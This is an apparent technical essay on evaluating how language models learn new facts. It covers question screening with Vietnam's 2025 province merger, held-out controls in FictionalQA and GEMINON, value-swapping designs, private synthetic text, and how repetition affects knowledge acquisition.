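Screening assumes that a model that answers a question wrongly doesn't know the answer. Phan and Nguyen found many models for which this assumption would be wrong. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, so a commune in the former province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, for example, is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province various places belong to, identifying each place by its old address. They asked some questions plainly and began others with either "as of" and a recent month or a phrase about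 the 2025 reorganisation. They counted a model as knowing about the reorganisation if it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 places when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the places when asked the plain question, and GPT-5.5 gave the old province every time. With only a date added to the question, six of the 20 gave the new province for every place. A closed-book screen using the plain question would have classed most of these questions as unknown to models that could answer them.

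Some of these replies may be reasonable, because a question that uses an old address could be read as asking for the old province. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about 120 places using current names that also existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of these answers. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the places, so its tendency to do so doesn't depend on the old address.

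Grading can also hide what a model knows. When plain questions gave the old address, Claude Fable 5.1 often named the old province and then mentioned the change. Only 2% of its answers gave the new province alone, but 86% included it. A grader that accepted only the new province alone would have kept nearly all of these questions as ones the model couldn't answer, while a grader that searched for the new name anywhere in the reply would have dropped most of them.

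This matters for a test of learning because training on recent articles could change which answer a model gives without teaching it anything new. A model that has already learned both maps might go from almost no correct answers to almost all correct after training on a few hundred articles that use the new provinces. That change would still be useful to anyone updating the model.

Adding a date to the question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20% of the places when the question included a date, and for 78% when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Gemini gave an outdated answer to a question about the Pakistan Cricket Board that included a date, which may be a similar case.

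Mentioning the reorganisation in the question has the opposite fault, because it helps models guess. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the test for knowing about the reorganisation, rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned it. The model may have inferred that a province had merged with a neighbour and picked a likely one. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that had responded in the same way scored between 1% and 8%. A date is therefore the safer addition for screening. Questions about single events also largely avoid this difficulty, because they have no earlier answer for the model to fall back on.

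### Screening without distorting the result

An evaluator can choose the questions using one set of attempts, then measure the baseline using a new set in the same format as the final test. If answers vary between runs, several new attempts per question will give a steadier baseline. After training, the evaluator should ask the questions in the same way, including any date given in the prompt, so that the effect of a change in wording isn't mistaken for learning.

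The screening model should preferably not be one of the models being compared. Suppose two models can each answer 39.7% of the questions, and a question is kept if the first model fails it once. In the illustration, the first model's fresh baseline falls to 19.9%. The second model's baseline falls equally far only if the same questions are hard for it, and stays at 39.7% if its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. With a lower baseline, the first model has more room to improve and may appear to learn more. Using an outside model, as Liu and colleagues do, leaves in some questions that the tested models can already answer, but a fresh baseline for each model accounts for them.

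Comparing scores on the full and screened sets of questions shows whether the questions left after screening are unusual. Suppose a model can already answer 40% of the full set and learns half of the rest. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. If screening removed every question the model could already answer, its accuracy would rise from 0% to 50%. The plain gains are 30 and 50 points, but the normalised gain, which is the fraction of the possible improvement achieved, is 0.5 in both cases. A clearly lower normalised gain on the screened set would suggest that the remaining questions are harder to learn or that more of them are faulty. Other researchers can make this comparison only if the evaluator also publishes the dropped questions.

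## Whether training on fiction teaches the facts or the pattern

Even with a fresh baseline, a model may score higher after training either because it learned the facts in the documents or because it learned what answers in the invented world usually look like. For example, an evaluator might invent a country where most mayors are retired teachers. After reading about fifty of its towns, a model can guess the former job of a mayor it has never read about. Screening can't prevent this, because the model did not know the pattern before training.

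Evaluators can measure the effect with held-out facts, which are of the same kind as the trained facts but don't appear in the training text. If the model improves on these as well, that improvement didn't come from training on them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses the same control to test whether models memorise their own wrong answers. There, the held-out set helps rule out a general shift in the models' confidence.

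### The held-out events in FictionalQA

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on every document they had generated for two-thirds of their 100 invented events, and held out the rest. About six of the 128 sequences in each training batch (5%) were fiction, and the others were ordinary web text. When half or all of the batch was fiction, models seemed to memorise the documents word for word without getting better at anything else. The researchers trained the model only on documents, not on questions. To score a four-option question, they ranked the options by how well the model predicted each one as the answer.

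| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained events | 633 of 1,984 (31.91%) | 899 of 1,984 (45.31%) | 13.41 |
| Held-out events | 321 of 1,052 (30.51%) | 457 of 1,052 (43.44%) | 12.93 |

The model improved almost as much on stories it had not trained on as on those it had. The gains differ by 0.48 points, or about ten of the 1,984 questions about events it had trained on. The fiction caused the improvement, since a smaller Llama model trained only on the web text did not improve.

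A difference of half a point is too small to distinguish from chance. If the questions are independent, the published counts give a standard error of about 1.7 points on the difference, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +4. The real uncertainty is larger, because a model that answers one question about an event correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly too. The difference also understates the share of facts learned, because the model would have guessed some of those answers anyway. To correct for this, we can divide 0.48 by the 56.6 points between the final held-out score and 100%, which suggests that the model learned about 1% of the facts, though up to about 7% would fit the data.

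The model may still have learned something about particular events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained it on a different split of the data, which included every event but held out five of each event's 15 documents. Both splits have about 1,000 training documents. The model became better at predicting the answers when its training covered all the events, so reading about an event probably helped somewhat. But documents about 100 events may also teach the general pattern better than documents about 67. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that their models learned mainly from the overall distribution of the text, and that the small extra gain on trained events might reflect individual facts.

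### Options that reveal the answer

One held-out question is who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Before training, the model ranked "tie" first and Thomas Bright second. After training, it chose Bright, the only person on the list. The training documents contained nothing about the waterfall, but in hundreds of them invented people discover and establish things.

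Another question, from the trained events, is about the entrepreneur behind a fleet of AI-driven ice cream carts. Three of its options are people: Lila Harrington, Lillian Abbott and Lila Sorvino. The model ranked Sorvino last before training and first afterwards. Knowing that the answer must be a person would not have been enough to pick her out from the other two, so this is better evidence that the model learned a fact.

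For both trained and held-out events, over a third of the gain came from questions on which the model stopped choosing the recurring option "Western and Eastern". It had previously chosen that option in 93 of the 357 trained-event questions that it newly got right, and in 54 of the 183 held-out ones. Without these cases, the gains fall to 8.7 points for trained events and 7.8 for held-out ones. The model might have got some of these questions right with a better option in its place. The held-out gain is still substantial without them, so replacing this option would not have solved the problem.

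Another published count also suggests that the gains depend on the form of the answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues marked whether each answer appears in its source document. Of the questions about trained events that the model first got wrong, it later answered 34.6% correctly when the answer appeared in the document and 12.4% when it did not. The figures for held-out events, whose documents the model had never seen, are similar at 32.0% and 12.1%, so the gap need not come from reading the documents. Answers that appear in a document may be easier to recognise, perhaps because many of them are names or short phrases.

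Some questions, such as the one about the diary, have the opposite fault of more than one acceptable option. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest this is one reason even their largest models level off at around 50%. Both faults narrow the gap between trained and held-out events, because a model can be marked wrong on a fact it has learned when several options are acceptable, and can get a fact it hasn't learned right when the wrong options are easy to eliminate.

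Other multiple-choice tests have this weakness too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. The model reached 83% accuracy on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An evaluator could do the same with FictionalQA by training a model on the options for some events and testing it on the others. Accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing would show how much the options reveal. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a simpler check, in which three strong models try to answer from the options alone and a majority vote decides whether to flag the question.

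*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) objects that choosing the right option without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, since a model may work out the question from the options and then solve it. This is a fair point about tests of mathematics or science, but it hardly applies to invented facts, because a model that reconstructs "Who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon?" still has no way to know the answer.

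### Fiction by the same author

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that their stories overlap. This may be because GPT-4o wrote all of them, and language models tend to repeat themselves when they write fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made little difference, and neither did telling the models what to avoid. FictionalQA's designers relied on both methods.

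*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found some combination of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" in 66.6% of nearly 20,000 stories by language models. The names Mara and Elara were also common, as were clockmakers, fishermen and librarians. The ice cream question above includes two women named Lila, and when GPT-5 invented a replacement for Taylor Swift in another benchmark, it called her Lila Starling. If a test's corpus has the same habits, a model can do well by learning that invented keepers are usually called Elias.

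Rejecting duplicates removes only some of this. For one dataset in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, a Qwen model invented facts on 100 topics, including "fictional lighthouses and their keepers". A program rejected any entity or question that had already appeared, until each topic had 100 questions. But it allowed answers to repeat, so a hundred different lighthouses could still share a few keepers' names. In a test of learning, an evaluator should also count how often each answer occurs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes other methods for names, including banning a list of 20 and limiting each model to three uses per name.

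To find out whether shared vocabulary explained the held-out gain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model was right before and after training. There are four possible outcomes for the trained events and four for the held-out ones, which makes 16 pairs of groups. For each pair, they collected the words in the source documents and calculated the Jaccard similarity,

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

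which is the number of words found in both groups divided by the number found in either. If shared words had helped, the questions that the model newly got right in the two sets should have had unusually similar documents. Their similarity was 0.347, but the newly correct trained questions were more similar, at 0.382, to the held-out questions that the model still got wrong. Comparing named entities, or the answers instead of the documents, gave no clearer sign of a link.

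The analysis rules out a simple explanation based on shared words, but it is a weak test of whether the stories are alike. Jaccard similarity depends heavily on the sizes of the groups, since a small set of words can't cover much of a large one. The lowest score, 0.183, comes from comparing the documents for 994 questions with those for 47. More importantly, the measure can't detect a shared form. "Thomas Bright" and "William Linton" share no words, yet training on many sentences about people like Linton could teach a model to predict a name like Bright.

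### What GEMINON borrows from Pokémon

Liu and colleagues took GEMINON's types, moves and abilities from the real games. A model with prior knowledge of Pokémon could therefore infer Boreling's type from an article that mentions only its move, Powder Snow, which is an ice move in the games. Its correct answer would count as having learned the type from the article, even though it had learned only the move and combined it with prior knowledge.

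The classifications, like the names, often hint at a creature's other attributes. Boreling, an ice creature, is the "Frost Geminon", and Caelumin, whose ability is Illuminate, is the "Beacon Geminon". Others are harder to guess. The ghost Phantatch, for example, is the "Spore Geminon". When Liu and colleagues trained a model on text generated under differential privacy, scores for most attributes stayed near zero, but classification improved noticeably. They think this is because a model can infer classification more easily from surface patterns.

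GEMINON has some protection against this problem. Its questions aren't multiple choice, so a model can't find the answer by elimination. The test prompt also includes seven worked examples about real Pokémon, such as one that gives Totodile's classification as "Big Jaw Geminon". These examples show the form of the answers even to the untrained model, so training can't raise the score merely by teaching that form.

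The 120 creatures that appear in only one article are close to a held-out control, although the model still trains on each of those articles about 1.6 times on average.

| Gemma 3 model | Creatures with one article, before | After | Creatures with about 200 articles per fact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 88.2% |
| 4B | 0.9% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 96.4% |

The larger model gained 4.1 points on the rarely mentioned creatures and 95.3 on the others. The pattern and a single article together therefore added about four points, so nearly all of the 95.3-point gain must come from repeated facts. This result is far clearer than FictionalQA's.

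The same control matters more when scores are low. Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model directly on the corpus under a weak privacy guarantee, and it scored 4.3% on the frequently mentioned creatures. That is about three points above its baseline but below the 5.0% that ordinary training gave on creatures with one article, so the private model may have learned only which answers are common.

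### Renaming real people and works

Some designers start with real questions and change the names. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReSeek* to build FictionalHot, a benchmark for models that search for information. They sampled 10% of the questions from seven existing benchmarks and had GPT-5 replace the real entities with invented ones while keeping the structure of the reasoning. GPT-5 also wrote encyclopedia articles containing new facts about the invented entities, such as the 2007 release of an album by Lila Starling. The researchers then added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

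Renaming removed the advantage of knowing the original answers. Without search, a Qwen model with seven billion weights answered 40.8% of questions correctly on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but 0.1% on FictionalHot. Li and colleagues' search system did about equally well with this model (6.1%) and a smaller one (5.9%), which they take as a sign that the test separates reasoning from stored knowledge.

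Scores this low are hard to interpret, however. The search system may have failed to find the new articles, or GPT-5 may have written questions that its articles don't clearly answer. Giving the model the correct article would distinguish between these possibilities, but the main results don't include such a run. *MemGym* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports scores both with and without memory. After real names and numbers were replaced and some other fixes were made, the average score without memory was 0.113, down from between 0.70 and 0.85 in an earlier trial. With the full memory it was 0.808, which shows that the altered questions still had answers that a model could find.

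An evaluator could use FictionalHot to test learning by training a model on the new articles and asking the questions closed-book. Because the articles preserve the original structure, a renamed singer may keep much of the original singer's career, and a model that recognises the outline could fill in details from memory. This wouldn't directly raise its score, because the questions have new answers and the original ones count as wrong. Models also seem to give the original answers rarely. In *MemoReason* (2026), which pairs real tasks with invented ones of identical structure, accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented versions, but the wrong answers seldom repeated the real ones. Still, if GPT-5 left a detail unchanged, such as the singer's nationality, a model could answer a question about it from old knowledge. Comparing the old and new answers and dropping questions where they match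 would prevent this.

### What each control isolates

Holding out whole entities or events measures everything a model can gain from learning the pattern. It requires only one training run, and the evaluator can subtract the gain on held-out items from the gain on trained ones. The two groups should be closely alike, so it is best to assign items to them at random. An evaluator can also leave out one attribute of a creature that the corpus otherwise describes fully. Success on that attribute would show how much a model can infer from the creature's other facts, such as its type from its move.

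If each value is drawn independently of the names and the other attributes, as in Zucchet and colleagues' artificial biographies, a model cannot infer the value from them. A model that doesn't know the facts can then improve its score only by learning which values are common, and an evaluator can calculate that improvement in advance.

Asking for a free answer prevents a model from finding the answer by elimination, but it might miss facts that the model has begun to learn. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could consistently tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves. Davidson and colleagues also asked related questions with different answers, such as the cure for a real disease. This helps to catch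 a model that has only learned to say "Hoibalbali" whenever someone asks about a cure.

If the evaluator uses multiple-choice questions, the wrong options should come from the same fictional world as the answer and be the same kind of thing. For the Waterfall Whisper question, they could be three other people from the same story. The model would then have to know who made the discovery, because it couldn't find the answer just by knowing that it is a person or which names belong to that story. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' newer options, which GPT-5 mini wrote with the story in its prompt, are closer to this, but their published training results all use the old ones. With good options, accuracy on held-out events should stay near 25%, so the held-out set also checks the options.

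### Swapping the values

A stricter control uses two versions of the same world, with the same names and values but different pairings. Each creature then serves as its own control. Using four GEMINON creatures and their abilities, the two worlds could look like this:

| Creature | Ability in world A | Ability in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Boreling | Berserk | Illuminate |
| Caelumin | Illuminate | Suction Cups |
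| Phantatch | Suction Cups | Drought |
| Phantrain | Drought | Berserk |

The evaluator trains one copy of a model on documents about world A and another on documents about world B, asks both the same questions, and marks every answer against the answer keys for both worlds. Learning which abilities exist raises a copy's score equally on both keys, while learning that Boreling has the ability Berserk, a fact specific to world A, raises it only on A's key.

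Suppose there are 100 creatures, with one four-option question about each. The options are the ability from world A, the ability from world B and two phrases that any reader of the documents could rule out. Before training, the model guesses and gets 25 right. The copy trained on A learns ten of the facts. For the other 90 creatures, it rules out the two odd phrases and picks between the remaining abilities at random, choosing A's ability for 45 creatures and B's for the other 45. It scores 55 on A's key and 45 on B's. Its accuracy has risen by 30 points, but the 10-point difference between its scores on the two keys shows that it learned only 10% of the facts.

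Now suppose the designer chose names to suit world A, so the names give hints, as GEMINON's do. A copy that doesn't know the fact then picks A's ability 60% of the time and B's 40%.

| | Score on A's key | Score on B's key | Own key minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 10 + 54 = 64 | 36 | 28 |
| Copy trained on B | 54 | 36 + 10 = 46 | −8 |

The first copy alone would suggest that the model had learned 28% of the facts, but the average of 28 and −8 is 10, the correct figure. In general, if each copy knows a share k of the facts and otherwise gives A's answer at rate a and B's at rate b, the average difference is

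½[(k + (1 − k)a − (1 − k)b) + (k + (1 − k)b − (1 − k)a)] = k.

The hints in the names cancel out if both copies of the model learn the same share of the facts and rely on the hints equally. They may not rely on them equally, because documents about world B would teach a model that the names are misleading. Assigning the names at random avoids this problem.

Other studies have used parts of this design. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which tested whether models can report which information influenced their answers, trained a control group on the same examples with the target statements shuffled among them. This kept the format but broke the connection between each example and its statement. *DATE-LM* (2025) trained models on some factual questions with the real answers consistently replaced by others, and counted a replacement as learned only if the model gave that exact answer.

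The two copies must start from the same untrained model. Davidson and colleagues found that when they taught a model one answer to a question and later a different one, it produced the new answer but often confirmed both as correct. A single model trained on world A and then on world B could therefore seem to know both worlds, and the comparison would fail.

Swapping values is easy in a corpus made from templates, because a program can regenerate the documents with the new values. Linked attributes have to be swapped together, so a designer who swapped Boreling's attack would also have to swap its other battle statistics and their total. Documents written by a language model are harder to convert. In the journal note, Boreling's trainer reasons about when Berserk takes effect. If "Illuminate" replaced "Berserk", the explanation would no longer fit, so the model would have to rewrite the note.

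## Whether results on invented facts hold for real ones

Held-out facts and swapped values can show that a model has learned invented facts, but not that a training method that works on imaginary creatures will also work on news. ContinuousBench allows the most direct comparison, because Liu and colleagues train the same two Gemma 3 models on both invented and real facts, using corpora of about the same size and 10,000 steps of 32 documents each.

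A reply on the GEMINON track has to match the answer exactly, while on the NEWS track another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judges whether the reply contains everything in the answer.

| Gemma 3 model | Track | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GEMINON | 1.0% | 88.2% | 87.2 | 88.1% |
| 4B | GEMINON | 1.1% | 96.4% | 95.3 | 96.4% |
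| 1B | NEWS | 9.6% | 51.3% | 41.7 | 46.1% |
| 4B | NEWS | 14.1% | 70.4% | 56.3 | 65.5% |

The models learned most of the facts in the corpus about the frequently described creatures, and achieved roughly half to two-thirds of the possible gain on the news. Normalising hardly changes the comparison because all four baselines are low.

### Why the news scores are lower

Free wording explains only part of the gap. GEMINON's answers are numbers and fixed labels, while a news answer can take several forms, such as "the US" and "the United States". If NEWS replies had to match the answer exactly, the 4B model would score 47.1%. The judge raises that to 70.4%, but the model scores 97.4% on creatures when the same judge marks them. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the program cuts each reply at the first comma before marking, so a date such as September 14, 2025 may lose its year.

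Differences in the amount of support don't explain the gap either. The 560 NEWS questions behind these scores all have at least 200 supporting articles, and almost half have 400 or more, while a GEMINON fact has about 200. On the 294 news questions with 200 to 399 articles, the 4B model scored only 58.5%, so the gap between the tracks is wider at similar levels of support than in the overall scores.

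The remaining differences are in the text and the questions. A GEMINON encyclopedia entry can state nearly all of a creature's attributes in four sentences, while a news article may mention the tested answer once among hundreds of words about something else. Liu and colleagues also point out that they did not add reworded copies of the news, which other researchers use to help models learn facts. GEMINON's questions follow a few templates, while each NEWS question is worded differently, and the model has to identify which event the question refers to before it can recall anything about it.

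Faulty questions lower the news score too, but probably not by much. The 4B model correctly answered 92% of the questions that had 600 to 799 supporting articles, so few of those can have a wrong answer in the key. The published results can't separate the effect of noisy text from that of harder questions, because the two tracks differ in both.

### Private text and Private Evolution

ContinuousBench also lets researchers check whether different training texts rank in the same order on both tracks. Liu and colleagues make ordinary synthetic text by training a Gemma model on the corpus and having it write new documents in the same style. They then train a fresh copy of a Gemma model on those documents and test it on the questions.

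Private synthetic text comes from a generator trained under differential privacy. A randomised algorithm M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which is about 1.6 in a million here. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at ε = 100 it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is a very weak guarantee. To limit each record's influence, the training program caps the size of each document's gradient (the change to the weights that would best reduce the loss on that document) and adds random noise to the total. Liu and colleagues suspect that capping the gradients interferes most with learning names and numbers, because rare tokens produce large gradients.

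Private Evolution uses a generator without training it. The generator writes documents from a general prompt, and a differentially private procedure picks those that most resemble the real corpus. The generator then rewords these to produce the next round of candidates. Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds with a 1B-parameter generator. The method can improve the style of the documents but can't supply facts the generator hasn't learned. One of the resulting news articles wrongly gives Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea, Wales.

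### Whether both tracks rank the methods alike

Liu and colleagues' paper gives two different sets of scores for private text. For the 4B model on NEWS, the main text gives 20.55% at ε = 100 and 5.79% at ε = 10, while the appendix gives 25.89% and 19.64%. A score of 5.79% isn't possible on a test of 560 questions, since 32 correct answers would be 5.71% and 33 would be 5.89%. The appendix scores correspond to exactly 145 and 110 correct answers and appear in two separate tables. GEMINON has a similar mismatch, with 13.7% and 3.86% in the main text and 3.78% and 2.92% in the appendix. The scores for private text below therefore come from the appendix.

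| Training text | GEMINON, 1B | NEWS, 1B | GEMINON, 4B | NEWS, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original corpus | 88.2% | 51.3% | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary synthetic text | 86.3% | 53.0% | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Private text, ε = 100 | 6.9% | 16.8% | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Private text, ε = 10 | 1.9% | 14.5% | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Private Evolution, ε = 10 | 0.2% | 9.3% | – | – |

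The order is the same on both tracks, with one exception. On NEWS, the 1B model did slightly better with ordinary synthetic text than with the original articles, but the difference is ten questions and could easily be chance. Private Evolution comes last on both tracks, below no training at all. (Its NEWS score is from the first saved version of the model, because accuracy fell as training went on.)

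This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The rows differ mainly in how much of the corpus's information reaches the model, so almost any test of recall would rank them in this order. Evaluators more often have to choose between methods with similar scores, and the tracks can rank those differently.

One such choice is between training all the weights and using LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the 4B model and the original corpus, the two methods score about the same on GEMINON (96.4% for full training and 96.7% for LoRA), but full training scores higher on NEWS, by 70.4% to 63.9%. With the 1B model, full training scores higher on GEMINON, by 88.2% to 85.0%. LoRA scores higher on NEWS, by 54.5% to 51.3%, although that difference is only 18 questions.

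The effect of the private generator's size also differed between invented and real facts. At ε = 100, a 4B model trained on private text about GEMINON's invented creatures scored 9.0% when a 1B generator had written the text and 3.8% when a 4B generator had. On NEWS, the larger generator did slightly better, with 25.9% against 23.6%. The learning rate, rather than the use of invented facts, may explain this difference. The 4B generator did best on GEMINON at the highest of the three rates that Liu and colleagues tried, so a higher one might have closed the gap.

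The tracks also differ greatly in how much private text appears to preserve. At ε = 100, private text gave the 4B model 23% of the gain from ordinary synthetic text on NEWS but only 3% on GEMINON. Models learned more from the private news even though it resembled its original less, as measured by MAUVE. This metric compares the overall distributions of two sets of texts, and higher scores mean that they are more alike. For the 4B generator, the score fell from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10 on GEMINON, and from 0.74 to 0.43 on NEWS.

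### How the number of supporting documents changes the result

Most of that difference seems to come from repetition. GEMINON has only two levels of it, about 200 articles per fact or a single one, and on creatures with a single article the models reached just 3.0% and 5.0%. NEWS covers a much wider range. Liu and colleagues publish scores for questions with at least 200 supporting articles, at least 400 and so on, and subtracting one group from the next gives separate bands. These are the results for the 4B model, with a 4B generator for the synthetic text:

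| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Original corpus | Ordinary synthetic | Private, ε = 100 | Private, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6% | 43.0% | 27.7% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 13.6% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 16.3% | 14.6% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 12.8% | 75.9% | 72.2% | 25.6% | 21.8% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16.5% | 92.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 63.0% | 40.7% |

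Accuracy after training on the original articles rises from 43% to about 90%. Repetition may not explain all of the rise, since the baseline rises too. This may be because big stories more often involve people and organisations the model already knows. The top band is also small, and several of its questions may be about the same story.

For NEWS facts with 200–399 supporting articles, private text at ε = 100 raised accuracy by 2.7 points. It raised accuracy by the same amount on GEMINON, where facts have about 200 supporting articles. So at similar levels of repetition, this private text conveys almost nothing on either track. The overall result on NEWS looks better because NEWS also includes facts with 600 or 800 supporting articles.

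An evaluator's choice of repetition rate can therefore determine the conclusion. The same model, trained on the same private text, scores 13.9% on all 1,415 questions, 25.9% on those with at least 200 supporting articles and 63.0% on those with at least 800. An evaluator who tested only the last group would report that private text at ε = 100 preserves about 60% of the gain from ordinary synthetic text, while one who tested only creatures would call it a failure. Liu and colleagues could check this with the medium version of GEMINON, which has about 1,100 supporting articles per question, but their published runs use the smallest version.

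### Sudden jumps in artificial biographies

In some experiments, a small change in how often facts appear in the training text takes a model from learning almost none of them to learning most. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed artificial biographies with ordinary web text and trained small models from scratch. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up between 10% and 25% of the training text. Its accuracy rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training did not help much. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

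Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. To reduce its average loss, a model does best to use its capacity on whatever lowers the loss most. Learning more about web text helps on most of the training data, while one rare biography helps very little. Storing biographies becomes worthwhile only when they are frequent enough, or when the model is large enough that extra capacity no longer does much for the web text. If the loss on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M^(−α), the frequency f that a fact needs follows

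f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

In their experiments on biographies, the measured exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted.

Two studies of the same training method could thus reach opposite conclusions because one used a share of 20% and the other 40%. A small model could also learn none of the facts in a mixture from which a larger model learns most of them, so a trial run on a small model may be a poor guide to how a larger one will do.

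Gu and colleagues found signs of the same relationship in real facts. They tested published models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears in training data. In three model families, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts, and the trend roughly followed a power law. They caution that the jumps may be harder to see in a varied collection of real facts, because different facts have different thresholds. This could explain the gradual climb in the NEWS scores, but there are other possible explanations.

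Zucchet and colleagues found a plateau in models learning artificial biographies and traced it to attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. A pretrained model such as Gemma has presumably developed useful patterns already, so we may learn little about updating it from a delay seen in models trained from scratch.

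Zucchet and colleagues also found that models learned much more when they trained on a subset of the people first and on everyone afterwards than when everyone appeared equally often throughout training. Starting with a subset might help less with news, where a few people already receive most of the coverage.

### The form of the fiction

The way invented facts are written up also affects how well a model learns them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on FictionalQA's fact sheets, the structured lists from which GPT-4o had written the articles and blog posts. The models soon predicted the sheets almost perfectly, but their answers to questions improved less than with any other version of the training data.

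Besides being lists, the sheets are fewer and less varied than the usual documents, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge. The training set had only about 66 sheets, against roughly 1,000 documents in the usual version. Because fiction made up 5% of each batch in every run, by step 500 a model had been trained on each sheet about 45 times, compared with about three times for each document. The result shows that memorising a text doesn't ensure that a model can use its facts, but it isn't clear whether lists are inherently worse than prose.

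Gu and colleagues had much better results with compact text. They used biographies of 275,000 people from Wikipedia, each with ten paraphrased versions, and added short entries that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these entries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts, even though biographical text remained 10% of the training data. Compact statements may work well only when added to prose, since this model was trained on the short entries alongside varied prose, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models were trained on the sheets instead of prose.

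The order of sentences can matter too. Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers about each item in New News, then trained the models on these, which worked well. But when they put the news item at the start of each training conversation, the models learned almost nothing, because the item made the answers easy to predict and left little error for training to correct. Real articles often state the main fact in the headline and repeat it below, and the later mentions may teach less for the same reason. Template biographies state each fact once, so a test built on them would miss this effect.

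### What independent random attributes leave out

Real facts connect to other knowledge, but the facts in artificial biographies are independent of one another, so tests made entirely of invented facts can mislead evaluators about how models use those connections. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on facts about invented people and asked questions that required combining two facts without writing out the steps. The model failed when both facts were invented. When the training linked an invented person to a real entity, the model could sometimes combine the new fact with what it already knew about the entity. An evaluator using only invented facts would have concluded that the model couldn't combine facts without writing out the steps. The paper suggests that models may store facts from their original training differently from those they learn later.

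*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar failure with 100,000 invented people. Its models recalled up to 97% of single facts about one group, but almost always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when they could give the friend's name and birthday separately. A high score on direct questions about invented facts therefore does not reliably predict a high score on indirect ones.

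There is some evidence that results on invented facts do carry over to real ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on fictional worlds, including PhantomWiki. The models then did better on real question sets that require combining several facts, though training on real questions worked better still. This shows that a skill practised on fiction can transfer, but it is weaker evidence on whether the best way to store invented facts is also best for real ones.

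Learning invented attributes also rarely requires a model to give up an old belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how deeply models accept false facts, sorts those facts by how strongly they conflict with earlier training. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts much of a model's training data, while a false report that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 contradicts none of it if the model's cutoff is earlier. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the same categories for about 10,000 false facts and describes those dated after the cutoff as cases where the model has no prior belief to overcome.

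By this measure, an invented creature and a one-off news event are more like each other than like a change to an established fact. Testing a method on either one would not show whether it can replace the old names of Vietnam's provinces, which many models kept giving even when they knew the new ones. Evaluators who care about such updates should include them in the test, whether the other questions are about real or invented facts.

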